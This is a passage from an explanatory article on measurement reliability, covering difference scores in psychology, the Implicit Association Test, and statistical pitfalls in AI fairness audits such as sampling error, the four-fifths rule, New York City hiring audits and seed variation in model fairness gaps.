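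Fifty students did these tasks in the first study and 62 in the second. Another 42 students did three other tasks in the third. All but seven of them came back about three weeks later and repeated the same tasks in the same order. The flanker and Stroop tasks had 240 trials per condition, which is a lot by the standards of the field. Retest reliability was lower for the differences than for the response times behind them:

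| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker, first study | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Flanker, second study | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Stroop, first study | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stroop, second study | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Attention cueing | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Numbers and hands | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Large and small letters | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0 |

The last row is close to Overall and Woodward's extreme case. Students saw a large letter built from small ones and identified the large letter faster than the small ones. This advantage was strong and about the same size in both sessions, but a student's result in the first session did not predict that student's rank in the second. With usable data from 40 students, the 95% interval for the reliability runs from 0 to 0.29. The other estimates are also rough. For example, the interval for the first flanker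 difference runs from 0.12 to 0.61.

In the first flanker study, the standard error of one student's score was 24 milliseconds for matching trials, 32 for conflicting trials and 15 for the difference, so subtraction removed some of the error. But it removed a larger share of the true variation between students. If one ignores shifts in the group's average between sessions, the reliabilities imply that students' true speeds on matching trials had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds, while their true flanker effects had one of about 12. An error of 15 milliseconds would be small compared with the variation in matching-trial speeds, but it is larger than the variation in flanker effects.

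Hedge and colleagues think this happened because experimenters chose tasks that consistently produce an effect. A task becomes popular if nearly everyone shows the effect, and nearly everyone is more likely to show it when its size varies little from person to person. Developers of bias benchmarks could accidentally do the same. If they keep the items on which almost every model shows a stereotype, their benchmark will demonstrate bias convincingly but distinguish poorly between models.

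We don't yet know whether robust effects are usually unreliable. Krajcsi (2026) points out in *Reliability and statistical power* that the studies reporting the paradox mostly chose tasks scored as differences, and difference scores tend to be less reliable anyway. Nobody has compared robustness and reliability across a representative set of psychological tasks.

Some differences in the study were quite reliable. When Hedge and colleagues counted errors instead of timing responses, the flanker difference had reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.72. Students made few errors on matching trials, so the difference depended mostly on their errors on conflicting trials.

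### Other explanations for the low retest reliabilities

The students seem to have differed enough from each other for a test to separate them. They also filled in a questionnaire about impulsivity, and its scales had reliabilities of about 0.7 to 0.9. Their response times varied about as much as those of published samples from the general population.

However, *Can we measure individual differences in cognitive measures reliably via smartphones?* cites several other flanker studies with retest reliabilities of 0.77 or more, although they used at most 96 trials per score. Their participants varied more in age and education than Hedge's students did. Some of those figures include an upward adjustment for test length, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reliability depends on who is tested.

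The low reliability could also mean that people really changed over the three weeks. Hedge and colleagues doubt this, because most of their key measures were also unreliable when they compared two halves of one session. A later study, *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, got a different result. Its Stroop difference had a reliability of 0.82 between halves of a session but only 0.43 between sessions, while the response times used to calculate it had retest reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.93. Within a session, those participants differed from each other by more than the noise, so low variation between people doesn't explain why their order changed by the next session.

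### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is the best-known measure of bias that uses a difference score. In the version about race, people use two keys to sort faces and words. In one part, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share a key with unpleasant ones. In another part, the pairing is reversed. The score runs from −2 to 2 and mainly reflects the difference between the average response times for the two pairings. Someone who is faster with the first pairing gets a positive score, which researchers interpret as an automatic preference for White people.

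Defenders and critics of the Implicit Association Test broadly agree about its reliability. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) reports an average retest correlation of 0.50 across 58 studies. Greenwald, who helped invent the test, and his colleagues consider this good enough for comparing groups but too low for diagnosing one person's attitude. Internal consistency, the agreement between parts of the same sitting, averages 0.80.

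In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021), a harsh critic of the test, cites a study that gave the race IAT to more than 3,000 medical students three times over six years. Scores from different sessions correlated at 0.37 to 0.40. *Same same, but different*, a smaller study of healthy young adults, gave an IAT five times and found correlations between 0.26 and 0.58.

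The medical students' first and last scores correlated at 0.40, which was not the lowest correlation between their scores. If attitudes had drifted over time, the scores furthest apart should have correlated least. Greenwald and colleagues also report that reliability is about the same over long intervals as over a day or two, and that the average of eight IATs taken over two years has a reliability of 0.89. The standard formula for lengthening a test predicts this value from a single-test reliability of 0.50, if each score is a stable quantity plus new random error.

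The dispute is mainly about what is stable in IAT scores. Among the medical students, IAT scores correlated better with later IAT scores than with the students' own ratings of how warmly they felt towards each group, where the correlation reached only about 0.20. Schimmack takes this as a sign that part of what repeats is specific to the method. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) provide some support for his view in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, where they fitted models to data from 2,036 people who had taken the race IAT twice. The processes involved in answering accurately were adequately stable, while the associations the test is supposed to measure had poor stability. Elder and colleagues could not tell whether the associations change with the context or are stable but hard to measure. In either case, some of the IAT's reliability may come from how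 people handle the task.

Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated how precisely implicit measures score one person by resampling each participant's trials 2,000 times and recording how much the score varied. Project Implicit, the website where most people encounter the IAT, used to call a score of 0.35 a "moderate" bias. On the race IAT, the 95% interval around that score runs from 0.02 to 0.68, or from almost no bias to a strong one. The interval around a score of zero runs from −0.38 to 0.38. The website has changed its feedback since Cummins and Hussey first posted their results. Resampling one sitting captures only the noise within it, so these intervals are probably too narrow as estimates of a lasting attitude. The IAT was still the best of the six implicit measures they compared at distinguishing people from each other.

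Averaging over many people removes most of this noise, but the average shows a bias only if zero means no preference. Greenwald and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether it does. Blanton and colleagues put the neutral point about half a standard deviation above zero, which would mean the test exaggerates the share of people who prefer White faces by about 30%. Greenwald's side defends zero with a meta-analysis of 36 studies. Repeating the test cannot settle the dispute, because a misplaced zero shifts every score by the same amount each time.

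### How unreliable differences weaken correlations

Researchers usually want individual scores so that they can correlate them with something else, such as behaviour. Noise in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero, which psychologists call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Neither the true correlation nor the reliability of the other measure can exceed 1, so the expected correlation between a difference score and any other measure is at most the square root of the difference score's reliability. This limit is about 0.71 for a single IAT, which has a reliability of 0.50, and 0.63 for the flanker difference in Hedge's first study.

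Observed correlations are usually far below the limit. Suppose a bias score has a reliability of 0.36, a measure of discriminatory decisions has a reliability of 0.64, and the true correlation between the two is 0.50. The expected observed correlation is 0.50 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.24. Hedge and colleagues calculated that a study needs 29 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50, but 133 for one of 0.24. A study of 20 AI models would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the weaker correlation. A researcher might then conclude that the bias score is unrelated to behaviour when the true relationship is strong.

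The Stroop and flanker tasks, both meant to measure the ability to ignore distractions, produce large average effects but unreliable individual scores. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, list 12 studies in which the correlation between the two effects falls between −0.05 and 0.23. Either the tasks depend on different abilities or noise is hiding a shared one.

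A formula from 1904 is meant to undo attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In Hedge's data, it raises the Stroop–flanker correlation from 0.14 to 0.25. But the reliabilities are estimates, and when they are low, the correction becomes unstable. In a simulation by Rouder and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

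Attenuation lowers correlations on average, but a small, noisy study can still produce a large one by chance, and journals are more likely to publish it. Schimmack mentions a study of 12 people that reported a correlation of 0.58 between race IAT scores and brain responses to Black and White faces. He estimates that only 20% of the variance in IAT scores reflects racial attitudes, which would put the true correlation at 1.30, which is impossible. With the reliability of 0.50 that Greenwald and colleagues report, the corrected value would be 0.82, which is possible but very high for a brain-imaging study of 12 people.

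### Models of individual trials

Some researchers think the trouble starts when they reduce hundreds of responses to two averages and subtract. A hierarchical model uses every trial instead:

response time = person's usual speed + person's effect (on conflicting trials only) + trial noise

The model also assumes that the true effects of different people follow a bell curve. Researchers can then use it to separate real differences between people from variation in each person's responses, and to estimate the correlation between true effects on two tasks. Haines, Kvam and colleagues (2025) go further in *Tutorial on Using Generative Models to Advance Psychological Science*. They criticise psychologists for testing theories of individual differences on superficial summaries such as average response times, and recommend models that specify how each person produces their responses.

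Rouder and colleagues had developed and promoted hierarchical models, and hoped these would recover the missing correlations. They first analysed 24 existing tasks and found that trial noise was about eight times as large as the true variation between people. If this ratio compares standard deviations, a difference score based on 100 trials per condition has a reliability of about 0.44, and reaching 0.80 takes about 500 trials per condition. In their simulation with typical values, ordinary difference scores gave a correlation of 0.33 between two tasks whose true correlation was 0.78.

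Hierarchical models corrected this downward bias, but their estimates were very imprecise. Rouder and colleagues then applied the models to a large real dataset with four tasks and still could not say whether the tasks share a common ability. This is strong evidence because they wanted the opposite result. They concluded that the models' advantage is showing the uncertainty, which makes researchers less likely to mistake a weak observed correlation for a weak true one.

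*Putting the individual into reliability* disputes an earlier conclusion by Rouder's group that such studies are "bound to fail". It used hierarchical models that let trial noise differ between people, and found large differences that a single reliability for the whole task does not show. A person's trial noise may also be worth measuring for its own sake, since it has good retest reliability in some tasks, but it is a different trait from the size of their Stroop effect.

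Researchers have not found a common ability with more detailed models of decision-making either. *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* combined several datasets and found that the parameters for handling conflict hardly correlated between tasks. They did not even correlate detectably between two versions of the same task, one that mixed the trial types and one that put them in separate blocks. The blocks may have changed how people approached the task, so the lack of a detectable correlation between versions doesn't prove that the ability is specific to each task.

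Changing the task has worked better than changing the analysis. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023) modified the tasks to encourage people to process the distracting information. In five experiments, their flanker task and their combination of the Stroop task with a similar task each gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials.

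## How sampling error inflates fairness gaps between groups

Fairness audits compare groups of people, and one group is often much smaller than the other. Suppose a model is right about 80% of the people in group A and 80% of the people in group B, so its true gap is zero. An auditor tests it on 1,000 people from A and 100 from B. If the true accuracy is p and the test covers n people, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). That comes to 1.3 percentage points for A and 4.0 for B. The samples contain different people, so the error variances add:

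standard error of the gap = √(1.3² + 4.0²) = 4.2 points

Nearly all of this error comes from group B. Testing 10,000 people from group A would reduce the standard error only to 4.0 points. Keeping the original total but testing 550 people from each group would reduce it to 2.4 points.

### Why a fair model appears to have a gap

If the auditor repeated the test many times with new people, the gaps would average zero, because chance favours B as often as A. But audits often report the size of a gap without its sign. Errors in opposite directions then no longer cancel. For errors that follow a bell curve,

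expected absolute gap = standard error × √(2/π)

which is about 3.3 points here, although the true gap is zero. Roughly 23% of such tests would show a gap of more than 5 points.

Testing more models does not solve this. If a benchmark averages the absolute gaps of many fair models, each tested on its own sample of this size, the result will be close to 3.3 points instead of zero.

The inflation is largest for fair models. With the same standard error, a true gap of 5 points produces an expected absolute gap of 5.5, and a true gap of 10 points produces almost exactly 10. A developer who eliminates a true gap of 5 points would see the absolute gap fall, on average, from 5.5 to 3.3, which is less than half of the true improvement. When there are only two groups, keeping the sign of the gap avoids this inflation.

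### Comparing two models' gaps

Now suppose the auditor also tests a second model, which is 80% accurate for both groups too. If each model gets its own sample of people, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 5.9 points. If both models get the same people, the error depends on how often exactly one of them is right. When that happens for a share d of the people in each group,

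standard error of the difference between gaps = √(d/1,000 + d/100)

| What the auditor measures | Standard error | Expected absolute value if the true value is zero |
|---|---|---|
| One model's gap | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Difference between two gaps, separate people | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Same people, one model right and the other wrong for 16% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Same people, one model right and the other wrong for 6.4% | 2.7 | 2.1 |

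Two models with unrelated mistakes would differ on 32% of people, and pairing would have no benefit. Pairing helps most when the models are similar, such as two versions of one product.

Testing two models on the same people does not reduce the sampling error in either model's own gap, which still compares different people, and it can create false agreement between the models. If the 100 people from group B happen to be hard cases, every model tested on them will tend to look biased against B. Ten models with gaps in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence than they appear if all ten were tested on the same people.

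### Summaries of many groups

With more than two groups, an auditor has to condense many scores into one number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined the summaries that researchers and software developers were using, and added the variance for comparison:

| Summary | How it works | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min difference | Highest group score minus lowest | Microsoft's Fairlearn |
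| Max-min ratio | Highest group score divided by lowest | Fairlearn and a research paper |
| Max absolute difference | Largest distance between a group's score and the average across groups | Research papers |
| Mean absolute deviation | Average distance from that average | A research paper |
| Generalized entropy index | A measure of economic inequality, applied to group scores | IBM's AI Fairness 360, LinkedIn's LiFT and a research paper |
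| Variance | Average squared distance, dividing by the number of groups minus one | Nowhere |

They proved that several of these metrics overstate the true disparity on average. For the mean absolute deviation, the proof uses Jensen's inequality. Noise makes a group's measured difference from the average too high in some samples and too low in others. These errors cancel when the signed differences are averaged across samples, but not when the absolute values are taken first, so the average absolute difference is larger than the true one. A similar argument applies to the maximum absolute difference.

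For the variance, they could calculate exactly how large the inflation is:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group scores

This is the same split between true variance and error variance as in classical test theory, with groups of people in place of models.

The other summaries were harder to analyze algebraically, so Lum and colleagues simulated all of them. They divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, spread the groups' true performance evenly between a lower limit and 90%, and averaged 1,000 runs per setting. Every summary came out too high, and the inflation grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. A model could therefore seem to have a bigger problem with language than with age just because the data contain 40 languages and 15 age bands.

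### Correcting the variance

Since the formula gives the inflation in the variance, an auditor can subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

The correction Lum and colleagues use dates from 1954, when Cochran introduced it. Hedges and Olkin later popularised it for estimating how much an effect varies between studies. Researchers usually report negative estimates as zero, although the estimate is unbiased only if negative values are kept.

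In the worked example, the average squared standard error is (1.6 + 16)/2, or 8.8. The variance of two scores is half of their squared difference, so a measured gap of 3 points gives a variance of 4.5. That is less than the 8.8 that noise alone would produce on average, so the corrected estimate is zero. A measured gap of 6 points gives a variance of 18. Subtracting 8.8 leaves 9.2, which corresponds to a true gap of about 4.3 points.

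The correction gives a single estimate, but an auditor also needs a margin of error. Auditors often get one by bootstrapping. They draw new samples from the people already in the test, allowing repeats, recalculate the summary for each sample, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Lum and colleagues found that bootstrapping adds to the inflation. Suppose the model's true accuracy for group B is 80%, but it gets 76 of the 100 people sampled right. Accuracy in the new samples will scatter around 76%, so each sample contains the original error plus a new one. The error variance of group B's score roughly doubles, from 16 to 31.8. The average over both groups rises from 8.8 to 17.5, so the simple correction removes only about half of the noise in a bootstrapped variance.

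Their double-corrected estimator removes both layers. In each bootstrap sample, it estimates a group's error variance as

2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

instead of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the group's score in that sample. Lum and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups, repeating each scenario 1,000 times. The table gives the share of the 95% intervals that contained the true variance:

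| True accuracy of the groups | People per group | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all | 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| 80% for all | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90% | 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| From 10% to 90% | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When Lum and colleagues tested a model that was equally accurate for every group, the ordinary bootstrap interval wrongly excluded zero disparity all 1,000 times. This failure affects summary measures that noise can only push upwards. A bootstrap interval for the signed gap between two reasonably large groups doesn't have this problem. Lum and colleagues tried only the simplest type of bootstrap and left other types for later work.

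They then applied the method to the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it classified 87.3% of the rest correctly. White people made up 86% of the test set. About 130 people were in the category "American Indian and Eskimo", and about 15 were in the oldest of the eight age groups.

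The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity by race and by age in the true positive rate, the share of high earners the model correctly identifies. Both double-corrected intervals included zero. Sampling error matters more for this rate than for accuracy because only the high earners in each group count towards it. The model may still have been unfair. A handful of high earners over 85 is too few to show that it treats that age group like the others, and Lum and colleagues warn that a small measured disparity doesn't guarantee fairness.

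### The largest gap among many groups

The max-min difference is the highest group score minus the lowest, so the scores themselves determine which two groups the auditor compares. Lee and colleagues' AUC Gap works the same way. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one group's score is too high by chance and another's is too low.

Suppose a model is 80% accurate for everyone, and an auditor tests it once on 4,000 people. The expected gap depends heavily on how finely the auditor divides them:

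| Number of groups | People per group | Expected max-min difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.0 point |
| 5 | 800 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 400 | 6.2 points |
| 40 | 100 | 17.3 points |

Combining race, sex and age easily produces 40 groups. When the groups differ in size, the most extreme results tend to come from the smallest groups, so the group an audit identifies as worst treated will often be the one it measured least precisely.

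Testing each group for statistical significance only partly solves the problem, because at the usual 5% level, 40 tests of a perfectly fair model would flag two groups on average. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead builds the uncertainty into the summary. It calculates a "significant excess" for each group from the confidence interval around that group's disparity, then averages the excesses over all groups. The intervals come from a method that adapts to group size, which matters because bootstrapping fails in very small groups, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out. For example, if a model is right about all four people in a group, every bootstrap sample gives 100% accuracy and the interval has zero width.

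Any method that reports only statistically significant gaps will miss real harm to small groups. If a model is 10 percentage points less accurate for a group of 25 people, the difference will usually not be significant. Leaving small groups out of the analysis is worse, because then nobody will notice the harm. Lum and colleagues object that leaving them out further marginalises people who are already marginalised.

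### What toolkits and auditors do

Lum and colleagues surveyed open-source fairness toolkits in 2022 and found that most could compare only two groups. Google's Fairness Indicators could compare more, but users had to judge the disparity from bar charts and tables. Fairlearn and LiFT summarized the disparity across many groups as one number, but gave no margin of error for it.

Auditors also compare gaps or ratios with fixed thresholds. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) gives the toolkit Aequitas and official hiring rules as examples. How often a fixed threshold wrongly flags a fair model depends heavily on the sample size. A limit of 5 points would flag the fair model in the worked example 23% of the time, but only about 0.5% of the time if the auditor tested 1,000 people from each group.

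A reader who has the group sizes and rates can calculate a rough standard error even if the auditor didn't. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) explains that such details belong in the published report because regulators and procurement reviewers usually don't see the code and can check only what the auditor discloses. The paper proposes nine items that every audit should include.

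### When auditors have to guess people's groups

All the calculations so far assume that the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Companies and hospitals often don't have this information, so auditors estimate it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. The auditor can then count that person fractionally in each group.

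Random mistakes in group labels make real gaps look smaller. Suppose the model is 80% accurate for the 1,000 people in A but only 70% accurate for the 100 people in B, and the auditor mislabels a random 10% of each group as the other. The "B" group now contains 90 people from B and 100 from A. Its expected accuracy is 75.3%, the "A" group's is 79.9%, and the expected gap has shrunk from 10 points to 4.6. Testing more people would not correct this error.

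When auditors use probabilities of group membership, errors in those probabilities can also distort a gap. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) derives a general formula for this distortion. For a false negative rate, the distortion depends on how far off the group probabilities are, on average, among the people the model missed and among those it caught. It is small if the probabilities are accurate, or if their errors have little to do with the outcomes. A group's rate can come out too high or too low, depending on the direction of the errors.

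Wastvedt and colleagues compared this distortion with sampling error in simulations of 1,000 to 10,000 people. Larger samples reduced the sampling error but not the distortion. Sampling error was the bigger problem in most scenarios, except where group membership strongly predicted the outcome in ways that name and address could not capture. Both errors can be large for small groups, because BISG is also least accurate for some of them. Its AUC is between 0.93 and 0.95 for the four largest groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

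Auditors can't measure the distortion without the true labels, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the rates under a range of assumed labelling errors. They tried this on a model that predicts osteoporosis, with 100,000 test cases. Some differences in false positive rates between groups remained even with large labelling errors, provided those errors were unrelated to the model's mistakes. In the worst case they considered, with a 20% error in the group proportions and a perfect correlation between labelling errors and the model's mistakes, the intervals for all four groups overlapped. They think the two are probably unrelated here, because there is no obvious reason why someone with an unusual name for their group should also have an unusual medical history.

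### Why a ratio does not help

American employment regulators have traditionally divided one group's selection rate by another's instead of subtracting. Their "four-fifths rule" appears in 1978 guidelines published by the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

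A ratio of two selection rates contains the noise from both, and it becomes noisier when fewer people are selected. Suppose a fair hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from A and 100 from B. If it selects 80% of applicants, it will almost never break the four-fifths rule. If it selects 20%, it will break the rule about 29% of the time, and if it selects 5%, about 60% of the time. The rule also misses real differences. A tool that selects 20% of A and 15% of B has a true ratio of 0.75, but it would pass almost 40% of the time.

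How alarming a ratio looks also depends on whether the auditor counts correct answers or errors. Accuracies of 80% and 76% have a ratio of 0.95, while the corresponding error rates, 20% and 24%, have a ratio of 0.83. The difference is 4 percentage points in both cases.

Soon after the rule appeared, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979) calculated that the rule would often flag fair procedures and miss many discriminatory ones. The guidelines do allow for sampling error. A ratio below four-fifths may not count against a procedure if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, and agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure elsewhere. An auditor who checks only whether the ratio is above 0.80 skips these safeguards.

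The rule may not last much longer. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. That opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still be liable for practices with unequal effects, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the agency's part of the guidelines, effective January 2027, but the agency had not issued one at the time of writing.

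### Small groups in New York City's hiring audits

A New York City law bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a bias audit from the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate an "impact ratio" by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The ratio is each group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For tools that score applicants, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The required calculations do not include a margin of error.

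One of the rule's examples shows how uninformative such ratios can be. A fictional employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor divides them into 14 groups of 4 to 20 people. The highest rate is 75%, for Hispanic men and for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, and the lowest is 25%, for Asian women. Ten of the 14 groups have ratios below 0.80.

A fair tool could easily produce these results. If every applicant had the same chance of scoring above the median, the highest and lowest rates among groups of these sizes would differ by roughly 55 percentage points on average, more than the 50 in the example. The highest rate would average almost 80%, so a group that scored exactly as expected, at 50%, would have a ratio of less than 0.65.

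One applicant can change the ratios for every group. Only four applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, and three of them scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would have been 100% and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75. Even in the rule's larger example, with more than 2,500 applicants, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* advises caution about ratios from such small samples.

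The rule lets auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they justify this and still publish its size and rate. But a percentage cutoff is the wrong safeguard against small numbers. Among 168 applicants, a group of four makes up 2.4%, so the auditor has to calculate its ratio. Among 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to measure quite precisely.

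Employers may also use artificial test data when they have too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rule does not define that phrase, and its meaning is unclear because significance applies to a particular difference, not to a whole audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes more generally that the city largely lets auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

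The ratios are an exact record of what happened to last year's applicants, and sampling error is irrelevant to someone who only wants that record. But most people will read a bias audit as evidence about the tool, and the same tool could produce a very different table with the next 168 applicants. Even equal ratios would not show that the tool judged people's qualifications accurately. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that the impact ratio is convenient because it requires no information about who was qualified, and that it cannot measure accuracy for the same reason.

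### What the formulas cannot show

An expected absolute gap of 3.3 points is an average over many hypothetical audits. An auditor who runs one audit and finds a gap of 3 points cannot tell from the formula whether that gap is all noise, entirely real, or a larger real gap that sampling error made look smaller.

The formulas also assume that the people in the test are independent random draws from the population of interest. Real test sets often come from a few employers or hospitals, and people from the same place tend to be alike. If the 100 people from group B came from ten workplaces, and the model's results for colleagues correlated at just 0.1, the standard error of group B's accuracy would rise from 4.0 points to about 5.5. Auditors rarely know that correlation. If the sample is unrepresentative, the error could be any size, and sampling more people in the same way would not reduce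 it.

Even with a perfect random sample, the standard error of 4.2 points reflects only the choice of people. It does not include variation from the model, the prompts or the scoring method, although just retraining the model can change its gap.

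## How fairness gaps change when a model is retrained

Two models that differ only in their training seeds can be almost equally accurate overall but have different gaps between groups. Researchers measure this variation by training a model many times and testing every version on the same people. Some of the variation is still sampling error, because each version makes mistakes on different people, and a few changed predictions can change the gap for a small group.

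### Fifty training runs of a small network

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network to predict from US census data who had a high income, and compared its results for women and men. They measured overall performance with the F1 score, which combines how many high earners the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts a high income. Their main fairness measure was

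average odds = (|difference in true positive rates| + |difference in false positive rates|) / 2

They trained the network 50 times in each of three conditions, changing the initial weights (the random numbers that training then adjusts), the order of the data, or both. When both changed, average odds varied widely while F1 stayed fairly stable. Changing only the data order made average odds vary about as much, and changing only the initial weights made them vary much less.

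They also measured average odds after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Across epochs, the correlation between two runs' average odds was 0.94 if the runs used the same data order and 0.04 if they shared only their initial weights. The same pattern appeared in two other prediction tasks and with two other fairness measures.

Data order matters because the most recent examples strongly affect the model, especially its predictions for under-represented groups. High-earning women were the smallest of the four combinations of gender and income, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once late in training was almost twice that of any other combination. Ganesh and colleagues could control the gap by giving finished models one more epoch on the same data, ordered so that the last batches had equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This improved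 average odds about as much as established debiasing methods did.

To save computation, Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring the fairness gap at many epochs of one training run instead of training the model repeatedly. In their experiments, the gaps at different epochs of one run had almost the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. Van der Wal and colleagues advise treating large jumps near the end of training as measurement error, but the predictions of these networks really did change. The networks had a single hidden layer and saw the same data 300 times, whereas large language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so the method may not work for them.

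### Retraining language models

Earlier studies found similar variation in language models. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) examined models fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. Across random seeds, one model's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.80, while its fairness gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT from scratch 25 times with different random seeds. They tested each model on sentences in which a pronoun might refer to someone with a particular occupation. They measured bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the model's gender preferences and the real gender balance of each job. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds, although accuracy stayed close to 63%. A researcher who tested only one of these models could therefore have reported almost no bias or a great deal of it.

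Results for newer models are more mixed. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of Pythia 410M, a small language model, each trained with a different seed. The versions came from *PolyPythias* (2025), which trained Pythia models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found language modelling largely stable. The overall share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype also varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of only 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet, a similar benchmark. But on the CrowS-Pairs items about physical appearance, the highest and lowest scores were 19.44 points apart, compared with 3.94 for the whole benchmark. A category has fewer sentence pairs than the full benchmark, so each changed preference moves its score more.

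Even small variation in the overall score can matter when comparing training methods. Yahia and colleagues also compared models trained on different data, using one run per dataset. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked in the top 10% raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 for another. If seeds affect these models as much as they affect Pythia 410M, seeds alone give the difference between two single runs a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the drop of 1.85 could easily be due to chance.

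Speech recognition provides stronger evidence that seeds affect fairness in current systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model built on a language model, using 460 hours of recordings, with six different seeds. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. A 95% bootstrap interval for one run, which captures only the variation from the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. On new recordings similar to the training data, the overall error rate varied by 0.04 points, so a routine accuracy check would not have identified the less fair versions.

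Ginjala and colleagues then compared the effect of the seed with the effect of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three seeds and three compression levels. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3%. For the age and gender gaps, compression accounted for about 90% and the seed for less than 10%. The seed also mattered less when they trained on 960 hours of more varied speech.

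A small test set could exaggerate the variation between versions, so the researchers enlarged their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The bootstrap interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22, so the versions really did differ. Most of this variation followed overall accuracy, though, so the versions that looked less fair on accents were mostly the ones that made more errors in general. The ethnicity gap followed overall accuracy much less closely.

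From the spread across seeds, one can calculate how far apart two single training runs must be before seeds become an unlikely explanation:

smallest convincing difference = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation across seeds

Ginjala and colleagues divided the ethnicity gap by the overall error rate, and the result had a standard deviation of 0.108 across seeds. Two systems would have to differ by about 0.30 on this scale before the difference could be distinguished from variation between seeds. The researchers warn that six runs give only a rough estimate.

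Seed noise matters little when the effect is much larger. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model three times on each of two datasets and measured how bias in its internal representations shifted. The average shifts for the two datasets differed by 0.38, and the standard deviations across seeds were 0.013 and 0.024. Few researchers can make this comparison because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out, repeatedly fine-tuning large models is expensive.

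### Bias, variance and noise in a group gap

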